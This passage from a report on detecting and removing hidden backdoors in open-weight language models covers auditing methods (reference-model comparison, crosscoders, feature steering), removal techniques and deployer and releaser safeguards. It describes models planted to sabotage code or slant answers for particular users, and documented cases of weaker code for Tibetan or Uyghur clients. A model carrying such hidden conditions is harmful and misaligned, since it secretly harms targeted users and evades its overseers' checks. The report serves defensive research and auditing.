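Suppose the suspect model sabotages code for Belarusian housing charities. Ordinary conversations hardly ever mention them, so the reference model learns to copy the suspect's normal processing but not the hidden condition. When an auditor tries a prompt about such a charity, the two models should differ. Prompts with a similar meaning should also produce some difference, so the auditor does not need to find the exact trigger.

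Haselhorst and colleagues measure the disagreement on each prompt in two ways:

distance(x) = Σ ‖r(x) − s(x)‖

angle(x) = Σ (1 − cos(r(x), s(x)))

The cosine is 1 when the two lists of numbers point in the same direction, so the second score ignores differences in their size.

Both scores are taken just before the suspect model starts its answer, so this method needs no answers, while a matched-prompt test needs hundreds and a way to judge them. In principle it could find subtle sabotage as easily as a blatant payload, though none of the planted payloads was insecure code. It might miss a condition that takes effect only halfway through a long program.

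### Ranking 518 groups of prompts

To see what an auditor could learn from the scores, Haselhorst and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 write 518 groups of ten prompts, each group about one subject or kind of user. They asked for broad coverage and specified a few groups close to the triggers, but did not tell Claude that any backdoor existed. They used the same groups for every suspect and ranked the groups by average score.

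Here a z-score is the number of standard deviations by which a group's average exceeds the average for ordinary prompts. A z-score above 1.645 puts a group in roughly the top 5%, or about 26 of the 518 groups. A clean model would also have about 26 groups above that threshold.

The other measure, nDCG (normalized discounted cumulative gain), grades the whole ranking. Claude rated each group's relevance to the hidden behavior from 0 to 10, and relevant groups earn more credit the higher they rank:

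nDCG = Σ (relevance of the group at rank i / log₂(i + 1)) / (the same sum for the best possible order)

If only one group is relevant, nDCG is 1 when that group comes first, 0.5 when it comes third and 0.29 when it comes tenth. A random order averages about 0.14 in that case, because even last place scores above 0. The average is higher when more groups are relevant.

### A federal employee with a policy question

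In the planted condition closest to political targeting, the model favors redistributing wealth when a federal employee asks for a policy position. Haselhorst and colleagues obtained an nDCG of 0.63 when ranking by distance and 0.62 when ranking by angle, compared with an average of 0.31 for random orders.

The two parts of the condition showed up separately, even though neither reliably triggered the slant by itself. Prompts about education policy had a z-score of 3.14, and prompts from users who claimed to be civil rights lawyers had a z-score of 3.01. A matched-prompt test that varied one cue at a time would have missed both.

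The table compares this result with some of the others:

| Hidden condition or sensitive topic | nDCG by distance | nDCG by angle | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal employee asks for a policy position (planted) | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.31 |
| User expresses racist views (planted) | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.28 |
| User is obsessed with Harry Potter (planted) | 0.48 | 0.78 | 0.18 |
| Fixed phrase (planted) | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.17 |
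| Sensitive Chinese topics in Qwen2.5 | 0.54 | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| Sensitive Chinese topics in an older DeepSeek model | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.16 |

The method did better on the two political conditions than on the fixed phrase, which is similar in meaning to few other phrases. It therefore complements scanners that look for phrases.

### Chinese politics in Qwen2.5 and DeepSeek

The researchers had planted nothing in the models in the last two rows. For the released chat version of Qwen2.5 7B, they report that politically sensitive Chinese topics ranked first of the 518 groups, with a z-score of 4.40 by distance. Their summary figures suggest a slightly lower rank in at least one run. Two groups were relevant, and nDCG for the top ten would have been at least 0.61 if the more relevant one had come first, but they report 0.49 by distance and 0.26 by angle.

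As a control, the researchers trained the base version of Meta's Llama 2 to copy its chat version, and the Chinese topics scored below average. Turning a base model into an assistant therefore does not always produce this effect. In Qwen, it probably came from something in the model's own training after the base stage.

The result for DeepSeek was much weaker. The sensitive topics were in the top 5%, but no relevant group reached the top ten, so an auditor who read only the top of the list would have found nothing about Chinese politics. The nDCG was only about one standard deviation above the average for random orders. The model tested was a 7-billion-parameter base model older than Qwen2.5, so the result is poor evidence about DeepSeek-R1.

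### The Microsoft scanner and a semantic trigger

When Haselhorst and colleagues ran the first step of Microsoft's scanner on their Harry Potter model, only one of 512 outputs was relevant. It was a question about why the fourth book is called *Goblet of Fire*, and it lacked the obsessive tone that the trigger requires. The scanner looks for recurring strings, so a single question would probably have been useless.

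This tested only part of the scanner. The researchers used only one sampling setting, and the trigger appeared in about 5% of their fine-tuning examples, a much smaller share than in most of Microsoft's models. These differences, rather than the semantic trigger, may explain some of the failure.

The two methods might work better together. When the researchers scored all 512 outputs against the reference model, the Harry Potter question ranked second, between a string of digits and a line of arithmetic. An auditor could collect a model's leaked text and use the scores to decide which parts to read.

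### What the method needs

As in a matched-prompt test, the comparison will miss a condition that the reference shares with the suspect, because it cancels out. A deployer who distrusts a whole family of models can use a reference from another family, but the signal becomes much weaker. Haselhorst and colleagues retested two backdoored Qwen models with a reference based on Llama 3.1. The nDCG fell from about 0.75 to between 0.39 and 0.48, and few or no relevant groups remained in the top ten. Random orders scored 0.28.

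The test prompts also have to come close to the trigger. A few of the 518 groups were designed to do so, which makes the results look somewhat better than they otherwise would. Nationality would be fairly easy to cover, since ten prompts for each of about 200 countries is only 2,000, and there would be no answers to score.

A condition based on the language of the prompt could be much harder to find. WildChat contains conversations in many languages, so if the suspect model sabotaged everyone who wrote in Russian, the reference would learn to copy that behavior during training. A deployer could remove the Russian conversations, but then the two models might respond differently to Russian prompts in general.

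A person still has to interpret the ranking, notice what connects education policy with civil rights lawyers, write prompts that combine them and examine the answers. Haselhorst and colleagues outline a way for a language model to do this but have not tested it. They also did not compare Claude's relevance ratings with human ones.

When an attacker who knew the method weakened the signal, the backdoor also became much less reliable, but this was tested with only one backdoor. All the suspect models in the study had between 7 and 9 billion parameters.

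The signal appeared within a few dozen training steps, while the backdoor was still misfiring. The method might therefore also detect a backdoor that a deployer's fine-tuning has weakened, but the researchers tested it only on a backdoor that was forming.

### Features that only one model has

Activation-matched finetuning ranks prompts, while a crosscoder lists features, which are directions in a model's internal activity that often correspond to a recognizable subject or behavior. The crosscoder learns which features two models share and which belong to only one, even when the models have different designs.

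In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, published in February 2026, Jiralerspong and Bricken gave two models the same text and recorded the activity in a middle layer of each for 100 million matched tokens, half from web pages and half from chatbot conversations. They then trained a crosscoder on these recordings. It learned a dictionary of 131,072 features and could approximately rebuild both models' activity using about 200 of them at a time.

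An ordinary crosscoder favors shared features, because one shared feature can reduce the error for both models. Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore reserved 5% of the dictionary for each model. Apart from a small term that discourages unused features, training minimizes

‖A − A′‖² + ‖B − B′‖²

A and B are the activity of the first and second models. The crosscoder rebuilds A as A′ from the shared features and those reserved for the first model, and B as B′ from the shared features and those reserved for the second. Claude Opus 4.1 then described each feature from the passages that activated it most strongly.

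They compared Qwen3-8B with Llama 3.1 8B, and an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 with OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. In each pair, the crosscoder assigned a feature for Chinese government positions only to the Chinese model. The DeepSeek model was smaller than the full R1 that CrowdStrike tested. DeepSeek built it from Qwen3, so the two findings are not fully independent.

### Turning the political feature up and down

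Jiralerspong and Bricken tested whether these features affected the answers by adding or subtracting a feature's direction while the model was writing. Qwen normally declined to explain the significance of June 4, 1989. It described the protests, the use of the military and reports of civilian casualties when the feature was turned down, and defended the government's actions as a way to maintain stability when it was turned up.

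Qwen's normal answer on Taiwan covered both Beijing's claim and the island's self-government. Turning the feature up replaced this with a statement of Beijing's position. The DeepSeek model normally described Uyghurs as benefiting from development, but with the feature turned down it mentioned discrimination and criticism of government policy. Across 30 sensitive questions, an AI judge rated both models' answers as closer to the Chinese government's position when the feature was turned up and further from it when the feature was turned down. Transferring the feature to the American model in each pair had almost no effect.

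The feature seems to concern China in particular. When the researchers turned it up and asked about controversies in other countries, the answers brought up the Communist Party. They also found narrower features for Taiwan, Hong Kong and Chinese lending abroad. However, these experiments can make a model behave strangely. With the Taiwan feature turned far up, Qwen answered a casual question by calling itself "the only legitimate government of China".

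Llama had a political feature of its own, for American exceptionalism. When asked which nation is the pinnacle of human achievement, Llama normally listed countries such as Singapore and Norway, but with the feature turned up it praised the United States. With the feature turned up further, Llama described America when asked to describe Italy.

An auditor would have to find such features among thousands of others. The crosscoder reserved 6,553 features for Qwen, and Claude flagged 251 of them as potentially important. Most of these concerned violence, hacking, sex and similar subjects, and many had close counterparts among Llama's supposedly exclusive features. Earlier research had also led Jiralerspong and Bricken to expect political features in the Chinese models. Their unexpected discovery of a feature in GPT-OSS that controls refusals on copyright grounds is better evidence that the method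 can reveal behavior nobody thought to test.

The results also vary between runs. The main Chinese government feature appeared in all five runs that reserved features for each model, but the Taiwan and Hong Kong features each appeared in only two. A Falun Gong feature appeared once, and changing it had no consistent effect on the answers. Each comparison takes about four days on one high-end GPU and roughly 500,000 queries to Claude, so few deployers would repeat it several times.

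It is unknown whether the method would find a hidden condition, because the researchers did not plant one. The method may not learn a feature for a cue that hardly ever occurs in 100 million tokens of general text. The researchers also had trouble in early attempts to compare a base model with its own fine-tuned version, the comparison a deployer would most want for a modified copy from a sharing site.

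### Why a flagged topic does not show intent

A word that a scanner picks out may come from ordinary training, and so may an unusual reaction to federal employees, for example if the model was fine-tuned on work for a federal agency. Petrowitsch and colleagues found the same problem with refusals. They trained one model to refuse harmful requests unless the prompt contained a certain word, and a control model to refuse the same requests every time. When they compared each model's weights with the base model's, words such as "illegal" and "unethical" stood out. In one version of the experiment, these words ranked as high for the control as for the backdoored model, so the comparison had detected training on refusals, whether or not a trigger could switch them off.

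Haselhorst and colleagues did not train controls of this kind. About 5% of the training data for each of their backdoored models consisted of prompts that came close to the trigger but had normal answers, so part of the signal for federal employees may come from training on such prompts, not from the hidden slant. The researchers found that the groups related to one backdoor seldom ranked high for unrelated models. This makes it unlikely that those prompts look unusual to every model, but it does not show whether the signal comes from the backdoor or from the data used to train it. They acknowledge the same difficulty with a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks. Prompts about automatic grading ranked first, but nearly all of the model's extra training had involved graded tasks.

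The paper's Llama 2 control suggests that the difference in Qwen comes from its later training, but that training could include training to comply with Chinese law, general safety training and ordinary conversations. One passage in the paper describes the behavior as deliberate, while another states that the comparison cannot establish intent, which is the better-supported position.

Jiralerspong and Bricken make no claim about where their features came from. When they call a feature exclusive to Qwen, they mean that Llama has no matching direction in its activity. Llama may still contain information about the Chinese government's positions and represent it differently. Its American exceptionalism feature could easily have come from training on American text, without anyone at Meta intending it.

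A flagged topic is still useful because it shortens the list of cues for a matched-prompt test. Testing every pair of cues takes about a million responses. If the ranking pointed to federal employment and policy questions, a deployer would need only four versions of the prompt: one with neither cue, two with one cue each, and one with both. To detect an 8.2-point rise in insecure code over the version with neither cue, the deployer would need about 550 responses per version, or 2,200 in total, after correcting for three comparisons.

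## What can a deployer do when no test rules it out?

A deployer that cannot rule out a hidden backdoor can still limit the harm it would do. Most ways to do this are ordinary security practices that work even if nobody knows the trigger. Researchers have also tried to remove unknown backdoors from the weights. These methods have worked well when the trigger is a fixed phrase, but researchers have hardly tested them on conditions such as nationality.

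### The exact version and its history

The deployer should first record exactly what it is running, including the weights, the tokenizer (which splits text into tokens), the quantization settings, the software that runs the model, the system prompt and the chat template. The template is a short program that arranges a conversation into the model's input. Somebody should read it, because a condition planted there would be visible as ordinary code.

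The deployer then saves its own copy of the files, with checksums, and sets its software to load that copy instead of the newest one, which programmers call pinning. A project that had pinned an earlier version of node-ipc would not have received Miller's peacenotwar message through version 9.2.2. Pinning does nothing about a condition that was in the model from the start, but it keeps test results applicable to the model in use and preserves the evidence if someone finds a problem later. Customers of a hosted service usually can't pin the files themselves, but they can ask for a dated version and regularly rerun a small set of prompts to see whether the answers have changed.

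When choosing between two models of similar ability, a deployer should prefer the one whose releaser names the base model, the training data and each later change. This documentation can be false, though signed files and AI bills of materials make parts of it easier to check. It is useful mainly because it identifies the base model, which the deployer needs as a reference for Khilar's method of reading triggers from the weights and for one of the removal methods described below.

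### Keeping identity out of the prompt

A deployer can withhold user details that the model does not need, since the model cannot react to a cue it never receives. A tool that repairs database queries, for example, does not need the user's name, email address, city or time zone. Removing these may also reduce incidental bias, such as the effect of user descriptions that Gupta and colleagues measured. An agent can look up the time zone or IP address, so the deployer should run it in an isolated environment with a neutral time zone and no open internet access. The application can keep the withheld fields in its own records, because the deployer will need them to compare groups of users.

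Withholding these fields cannot hide the prompt's language or subject. A user who asks in Ukrainian how to renew a Belarusian passport reveals a good deal, whatever the system prompt leaves out. Software can replace names and places with placeholders, but this question can't be answered without the country.

Translating every prompt into English first would remove the language cue and much of the writing style. It would also add translation errors, probably more in less common languages, and the translator is itself a model that may treat languages differently. Withholding cues therefore helps most when the condition depends on locale data that the application supplies, and it doesn't help when the condition depends on the topic.

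### Checking code and limiting agents

A deployer should treat generated code with the same caution as code from a stranger. It can scan the code automatically, run tests, and have a programmer review anything that handles logins, payments or personal data. If a scanner caught 80% of vulnerable programs regardless of the client, CrowdStrike's vulnerability rates of 27.2% for the Tibetan client and 19% for the baseline would fall to 5.4% and 3.8%. The Tibetan client would still get worse code, but the gap would shrink from 8.2 percentage points to 1.6.

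Scanners are weaker at detecting what is missing, such as the login check that DeepSeek-R1 left out of the app for a Uyghur group. Attacking the finished app, as Hirundo did, is a better way to find such omissions. A deployer can also use an established login component instead of letting the model write one.

Limits on an agent's permissions can block a payload even if nobody has detected it. The download command in Hu and colleagues' experiment would fail on a machine that cannot connect to unknown addresses, and an agent without access to credentials cannot send them to an attacker. These limits don't help if the payload is bad advice or slightly insecure code.

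### Comparing groups after launch

Real users present combinations of cues that no tester thought of, including return visits like the one that triggered the code copied from SweetAlert2. After launch, the deployer can compare groups of users by how often the model refuses their requests, how often staff have to correct its answers to them and how often the code it writes for them fails tests.

Groups also ask for different things, which can create a gap in error rates even if the model treats everyone alike. Suppose it gets 12% of questions about residence permits wrong and 2% of all others, in every language. If permits account for 60% of questions in Russian and 10% of those in Estonian, the overall error rates will be 8% and 3%. The deployer should therefore compare answers to the same kind of question. It should also have staff check a random sample of the answers each group received,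 because someone given a false deadline may never find out that the model was at fault.

The deployer should test the model again after any change to the recorded files or settings, including its own fine-tuning and changes the releaser describes as minor. It can rerun its earlier prompts to see what changed and add new ones in case the releaser has learned the old set.

### Removing a backdoor nobody has found

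Some of the 2026 removal methods rely on different backdoors sharing internal mechanisms, so disabling a known backdoor may also disable an unknown one. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (Bouger, Lasnier et al., 2026) tested this in six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, most of which had eight backdoors, each triggered by a phrase of three unusual words. The researchers trained a model to ignore one trigger by showing it texts that continued normally after the phrase, then checked whether the other triggers still worked.

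In Llama 3.1 8B, unlearning a trigger for German also suppressed one for French. Unlearning a trigger that made the model write "MY NAME IS BOB" hardly affected the French one, and backdoors that produced a fixed sentence mostly survived the unlearning of other triggers. Unlearning one trigger also suppressed another when the two removals changed the model's internal activity in similar ways. The result closest to a deployer's situation comes from Gaperon, where unlearning a trigger the researchers had added also weakened the language-switching backdoors from pretraining.

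Bouger and colleagues acknowledge that the models may simply have learned to ignore odd three-word phrases. When the researchers replaced one trigger with a row of ten owl emoji, unlearning the French phrase had little effect on the emoji trigger.

In *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026) describe how a deployer can disable much of an unknown backdoor by planting a second one and then removing it. In their main tests, the unknown backdoor made a model comply with harmful requests. They added a backdoor that had the same effect but a trigger they knew, then trained the model to refuse harmful requests even when that trigger was present. This also largely disabled the unknown backdoor, including versions triggered by Shakespearean style or by a certain sentence structure.

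The deployer has to guess the payload correctly. When the dummy backdoor produced an insult and the unknown one produced harmful answers, removing the dummy barely weakened the unknown one. A deployer worried about sabotaged code would have to plant a dummy that writes insecure code, which this study did not test. *Backdoor in the Loop* (2026) reports another failure, in a model that retrieves documents for search, where the dummy disappeared but the original backdoor remained.

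A third approach, in Li, Han and colleagues' *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026), weakens the neurons that a backdoor relies on. It first searches for a string that makes the model process harmful requests as if they were harmless. The strings it finds are mostly gibberish and look nothing like the real triggers, but they work about as well. It then compares each neuron's average activity with and without the string, and marks neuron j if

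a(j) − b(j) > η and (a(j) − b(j)) / b(j) > λ

Here a(j) is the activity with the string, b(j) is the normal activity, and η and λ are thresholds the researchers set for each model. In some layers the method also marks neurons whose activity changes sign. It then shrinks the weights of the marked neurons, about 0.1% of the total. The search depends on the payload being an answer to a harmful request, so it would need a new objective to look for insecure code.

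Two other methods do not require the deployer to guess the payload. *BackFlush* (Rachapudi, Vatsi and colleagues, 2026) teaches the model unrelated science questions and then makes it unlearn them. This worked very well in the paper's tests, but the cleaning also used the trivia questions from the original training, which a deployer would not normally have. *Plato's Form* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) trains pairs of clean and backdoored models and averages the differences in their weights. It then compares the suspect model with its base and shrinks the parts of the weight changes that resemble that average.

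| Method | Triggers tested | Attack success, before and after | Cost to ability | Semantic or identity triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlearning one known trigger | Three-word phrases, one row of emoji | Near 100% to near 0% for some other triggers, little change for the rest | Less than one point on three benchmarks, compared with training on clean text | None |
| Dummy backdoor | Random string, writing style, sentence structure | 55–93% to 0–7% | Little for Llama and Qwen, about 0.5 points out of 10 for Mistral | None |
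| Weakening critical neurons | Fixed words and phrases | 65% to 3% on average | About 3% | None |
| Unlearning unrelated data | Typos, repeated words, phrases, patterns | 93–99% to about 1% | Slightly worse at predicting ordinary text | None |
| Removing an average backdoor | Several kinds, including one described as a topic | 99–100% to 8–9% for the topic | 3 to 4 points of accuracy on ordinary prompts | Possibly a topic, no identity |

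The topic trigger in the last row may not have been semantic. Chen and colleagues describe it as semantic, but Li and colleagues use an attack of the same name with the fixed phrase "Discussing OpenAI". Chen and colleagues also tested an attack that depends on what happens in separate turns of a conversation. Removal cut its success rate from 60% to 9% in one model and from 77% to 6% in the other. This is some evidence that removal can work on triggers other than a fixed phrase, but none of the five studies tested a trigger based on who the user is.

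These figures probably overstate how well the methods would work elsewhere. Results have varied widely for an earlier method called CROW, which trains a model so that its activity changes smoothly from layer to layer. Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026), in *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, found that CROW left backdoors working 5% of the time in one model and 63% in another. The first model also lost about 15% of its ability. Li and colleagues measured an average of 45%, and Iwahana and colleagues measured 76% to 91%.

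Backdoors that sabotage code may be especially hard to remove. Kim and colleagues planted backdoors that made models insert a secret key into the programs they wrote. They then retrained the models on general chat prompts that contained the trigger but had normal answers. The backdoors still worked 84% to 92% of the time, probably because the retraining examples weren't about code. Their method, which edits the weights to cancel the backdoor's effect on the model's activity, cut that rate to zero. However, it requires knowing the trigger, and a deployer that has found a trigger has a good reason to drop the model.

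The researchers could measure these improvements because they had planted the backdoors. A deployer that cleans a downloaded model can test whether the model has become less capable, but not whether an unknown trigger still works. Replacing the model with a better-documented one is usually safer. If no replacement is good enough, the deployer can try cleaning the original model, but has to test the result as a new version.

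### A city help desk in five languages

Suppose a city in Estonia wants a chat assistant to answer questions about housing benefits, school places and parking fines. Residents write in Estonian, Russian, Ukrainian, English and Finnish. A contractor offers a fine-tuned model with 8 billion parameters under its own brand but cannot say which base model it used. The city should first ask for a model with a documented origin. If there is none, it can test this one in three stages, starting with the cheapest.

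In the first stage, the city records the files' checksums, scans them for malware, reads the chat template, and compares the tokenizer and weights with those of public models. A close match would suggest which base model the contractor used and give the city a reference model.

In the second stage, staff look for blatantly harmful answers that should never occur, such as an insult or an invented penalty. The city combines the five languages with eight descriptions of the user, such as an Estonian citizen, a Russian citizen, a Ukrainian refugee and someone who gives no background. It tests all 40 combinations because many Ukrainians write in Russian. With 42 conversations for each combination, or 1,680 in all, the city would probably see any payload that appears at least 7% of the time in any one combination.

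In the third stage, the city measures ordinary mistakes. It needs about 620 questions with known answers in each language to detect a rise in wrong answers from 5% to 10%, after correcting for four comparisons with Estonian. Native speakers check the translations. Staff read the answers in English translation, without knowing the original language, and score them for errors, refusals and omissions, such as a missing right of appeal. The city also runs the questions on two documented reference models.

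It should decide what each result will mean before it sees any of them:

| Result | What the city does | Whom it tells |
|---|---|---|
| A blatantly harmful answer that recurs with one cue and not with the control | Stops deployment and keeps the files and logs | Estonia's incident response team (CERT-EE), then the sharing site and the contractor |
| Twice as many wrong answers in one language, confirmed with new questions | Does not launch in that language | The contractor, and the staff who will answer those residents instead |
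| A smaller gap that neither reference model has | Delays launch and tests the likely cues in pairs | The contractor |
| No clear gap | Launches with restrictions and keeps checking samples in each language | City managers, with a note of what the tests did not cover |

The second row does not depend on anyone's intent, because residents who get wrong answers about their benefits are worse off whether the cause is sabotage or too little Ukrainian in the training data. If the city does launch the assistant, the assistant should not be able to change or close a case, and it should copy deadlines from the city's own database. If harm appears after launch, the city also has to contact the affected residents, and the data protection authority if the assistant exposed personal data.

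A useful report includes the checksums, the settings, the exact prompts, the number of runs, and the rates for the cue, the control and the reference models. It should describe a difference in behavior and leave open whether anyone planted it. The city should report a suspected backdoor to CERT-EE first. Security researchers normally report a flaw to the maintainer first, but here the maintainer may be responsible for it. The city should also keep a copy of the report, since a releaser may be able to edit reports on its own page, as Miller did with Resch's.

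## What norms would deter people who release models?

Open-source programmers already have a norm that separates protest from sabotage. In March 2022 the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source, accepted protestware that only displays a message, calling it a "non-violent, creative form of protest". It condemned the file-wiping code in node-ipc because such code also harms Russians who oppose the war and anyone else whose connection runs through Russia. It suggested that maintainers instead put messages in commit logs or use issue trackers to share accurate news with people in Russia.

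By this standard, a releaser could make a model add a line about the war to every answer in Russian, but could not make it leave login checks out of code for Russian companies. The Initiative said little about secrecy, perhaps because users can see a message when it appears. Still, disclosure does not excuse damage. SweetAlert2's author disclosed its behavior on npm, but the website visitors whose browsers froze had no reason to look there.

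### What a releaser owes

Some maintainers deny that they owe users anything. Rich Hickey, who created the programming language Clojure, made the best-known statement of this view in *Open Source is Not About You*, posted in November 2018. He told users that they were not "entitled to anything at all", including features, attention or an explanation, because open source is a "no-strings-attached gift".

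Hickey was answering people who wanted more say over Clojure, and he did not discuss malware. His argument defends a maintainer's right to decline work, but it doesn't excuse deliberate harm.

Neglect is a harder case because a norm against sabotage would not cover it. O'Reilly's *Four short links* (2018) listed Hickey's post beside a statement by the developer of event-stream, an npm package. The developer had passed the package to someone who then added malware to it. The same could happen to a popular model if its releaser handed the account to a stranger.

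In *Who Is Open Source About?*, Glyph Lefkowitz (2026) agrees with Hickey about users who demand free work, but argues that publishing code starts a lasting relationship that also benefits maintainers. They gain a reputation that brings jobs or clients, influence over how other people build software, and bug reports they can learn from. Lefkowitz also thinks an ethical rule is of little use unless breaking it has social consequences, but is not yet sure what those should be.

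Lefkowitz's view fits model releasers better than Hickey's does. Companies such as Alibaba and Moonshot give away models that cost a lot to train, and gain users, reputation and influence over what other companies build. Users can withdraw all of these, so a norm has some power to deter these companies. It has less power over an uploader with a new account, who hasn't gained any of these yet and so has little to lose.

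### Declared refusals and regional rules

An openly declared refusal is not protest or sabotage, because developers have to follow the law where they operate, and a deployer who knows about a restriction can work around it or choose another model. But a general statement that a model complies with local law isn't enough. China's Interim Measures are public, for example, but nobody could tell from reading them which requests Kimi K2.6 would avoid.

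Disclosure matters even more for slanted answers than for refusals, because someone who gets a one-sided answer may take it for a complete one.

Some differences in how a model treats groups of people should be off-limits even if the releaser declares them. Suppose a releaser disclosed in the model card (the page that describes a model) that the model writes weaker code for Tibetan clients. A deployer could then avoid the model, but a Tibetan client could still receive weaker code if their contractor ignored the card.

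### Candidate norms

These considerations suggest five norms for releasers:

- Do not publish a model that you have deliberately made to harm particular users. Do not knowingly publish one whose accuracy, security or willingness to help depends on the user's nationality, language or political affiliation unless you disclose it.
- List every intended regional or political rule in the model card. Say which subjects or users it affects, what the model does, and whether the rule is in the weights or only in your own hosted service.
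- Name the exact base model and everyone who has changed it since.
- Give outside auditors access to the training data, or publish the results of screening it, with the method and the sample size.
- Provide a public place to report flaws, where you cannot edit or delete the reports.

The word "knowingly" is there because almost every model works worse in some languages than in others. But it also gives releasers a reason not to check for such differences. They could counter the suspicion that they avoided checking by publishing matched-prompt results for the main languages and nationalities among their users, whatever the results are.

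Anyone who downloads a model needs to know whether a rule is in the weights, since a filter on the releaser's own service, such as Moonshot's, does not affect downloaded copies.

Screening a small sample can easily miss poisoned data. Suppose one training conversation in a thousand is poisoned, and the screening model is about as accurate as the one in Lamerton and Roger's test. A check of 100 conversations would have only a 4% chance of flagging a poisoned one. A check of 10,000 would have a 98% chance, but a person would have to read about 200 false alarms.

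Outsiders can often expose a false disclosure about the base model by comparing weights. It is much harder for them to show that a releaser knew about a hidden condition.

### Discovery, attribution and sanctions

A norm deters people only if they expect to pay for breaking it:

expected cost = chance of discovery × chance of attribution × cost of the sanction

A releaser who weighs risks against benefits will hold back if the expected penalty exceeds the gain. The expected penalty is the size of the sanction multiplied by the chance of discovery and the chance of attribution, which is the chance that investigators can show, after a discovery, who planted the condition and that it was deliberate. If the chance of discovery is 20% and the chance of attribution is 25%, the sanction has to be more than 20 times as large as the gain.

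The chance of discovery depends on how many people look. If each of k deployers has an independent chance q of finding the condition, the chance that at least one finds it is

1 − (1 − q)ᵏ

If each deployer who tests a model has a 1% chance of finding the hidden behavior, the chance that at least one finds it is 95% with 300 deployers and 18% with 20. But if all 300 try the same short list of cues, together they are little more likely to find it than one deployer would be. A deployer who finds something also has to tell others, so a public place for reports matters.

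The risk of false accusations weakens deterrence too. Suppose a guilty releaser has a 5% chance of being punished and an innocent one has a 3% chance, because people mistake incidental bias for sabotage. Planting a condition then adds only 2 percentage points to the risk, so the sanction has to be 50 times as large as the gain instead of 20 times.

The three kinds of releaser below face very different expected costs. The figures are invented to show how the formula works:

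| Releaser | Discovery | Attribution | Cost of the sanction | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known company | 40% | 25% | $500 million in lost business | $50 million |
| Pseudonymous fine-tuner | 20% | 50% | $1,000, the value of the account | $100 |
| State-backed releaser | 20% | 10% | $100 million in lost foreign sales | $2 million |

A known company has a lot to lose, so even mediocre detection should deter its management. The same detection may not deter an insider, who doesn't bear the company's losses. After the unauthorized change to Grok, xAI did not publicly name the person responsible. Internal records of who changed the data or the weights would help deter insiders, if insiders cannot alter those records.

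Comparing the fine-tuned model with its base model can show that fine-tuning introduced the condition, which makes attribution to the fine-tuner fairly easy in one respect. But even if discovery and attribution were certain, the fine-tuner's expected cost would rise only to $1,000, so better detection would protect users without deterring the fine-tuner much. Connecting the account to a real person, who could lose a job or face prosecution, would be a stronger deterrent.

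That might not deter a protester either. Miller and Squires both used accounts already known to be theirs, and publicity may have been one of their aims. The sanction was also mild in at least one respect, since most of the projects that Fan and colleagues checked kept using the colors package.

A state may consider $2 million a small price for access to one defense contractor. It can also compensate a company for lost sales, or threaten it with something worse than losing foreign customers. Deployers can probably deter a state better by reducing what it would gain, which they can do by reviewing generated code and limiting what agents can do.

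### What a signature proves

Signing a model can make attribution easier. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a standard from the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group. The releaser's software computes a checksum for every file in the model and signs the list of checksums with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the private key's owner signed the list and that the files have not changed since. According to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, the company has signed all the models it publishes in its own catalog this way since March 2025.

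A signature identifies a key, which may not lead to a person. Google (2023) expected that if a tampered model passed verification, the attack could be traced "directly" to the attacker. But the signing standard also accepts keys that no outside authority has vouched for, so someone who fine-tunes a model under a pseudonym can produce a valid signature that can be traced only to that pseudonym.

Hosting sites can tie signatures to accounts. In a trial described in OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025), Google's site Kaggle signed each upload with the uploader's account identity and recorded the signature in a public log. This makes it harder for a stranger to pose as Meta. Someone who stole Meta's login could presumably still get a valid signature, though Meta might notice the entry in the log.

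An insider could also change a model between the end of training and its publication. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) therefore recommends signing the model at both points. The paper also describes signed claims about how a model was made or how it scored on a test. A releaser could sign a claim that a model has no undisclosed political conditions. The signature would prove who made the claim, but not that it is true. The Coalition's remedy for a false claim is to trust the signer less in future. This could badly hurt a company, but it would have little effect on someone who can create a new key.

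Signatures also need someone to check them. In *Release signing can make a second WordPress update server safe to use*, Robertson (2026) found that the only key on WordPress's list for verifying updates had expired in 2021. The updater has skipped the check by default since June 2024.

### What an AI bill of materials proves

An AI bill of materials lists what went into a system. In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published voluntary guidance that sorts the minimum contents into seven groups. The minimum contents include the model's predecessor, the companies involved in training and fine-tuning it, a checksum of the weights, the origin of each dataset and a link to the producer's security contact. If Cursor had published such a list with Composer 2, programmers would have known on launch day that it was built on Kimi.

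This covers much of what the candidate norms require on base models, training data and reporting. No item specifically covers whether the model treats users differently by nationality or follows political rules, although a releaser could include that under known limitations.

Whoever writes the list can still make mistakes or lie. Sharif points out in a draft proposal for an internet standard that two common formats for these lists record a model's ancestry without cryptographic verification. The G7 guidance does call for the writer to sign the list, but a signature shows only who wrote it and that nobody has altered it. Even if DeepSeek signed R1 and accurately listed every dataset it used, the code R1 writes for a Tibetan client would be no more secure.

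### What hosting sites scan for

Hosting sites could raise the chance of discovery, but their scanners mostly look for dangerous code in files. According to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*, the site scans every file whenever someone uploads a change, warns users about unsafe files, and advises the owner to remove them. It also shows results from other companies' scanners. Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* describes one from Protect AI that detects malicious code in pickle files, which can run code when a program loads them. VirusTotal added its results in October 2025 (VirusTotal, 2025). These scans would not reveal that a model writes worse code for one nationality.

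Even conventional malware can spread on Hugging Face, as it did through a fake OpenAI repository in May 2026. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository* (2026) describes how somebody copied the model card of OpenAI's Privacy Filter almost word for word, but added a script and told users to run it. On Windows, the script installed a program that stole passwords and other credentials. The malware was in the script and what it downloaded, not in the model's weights.

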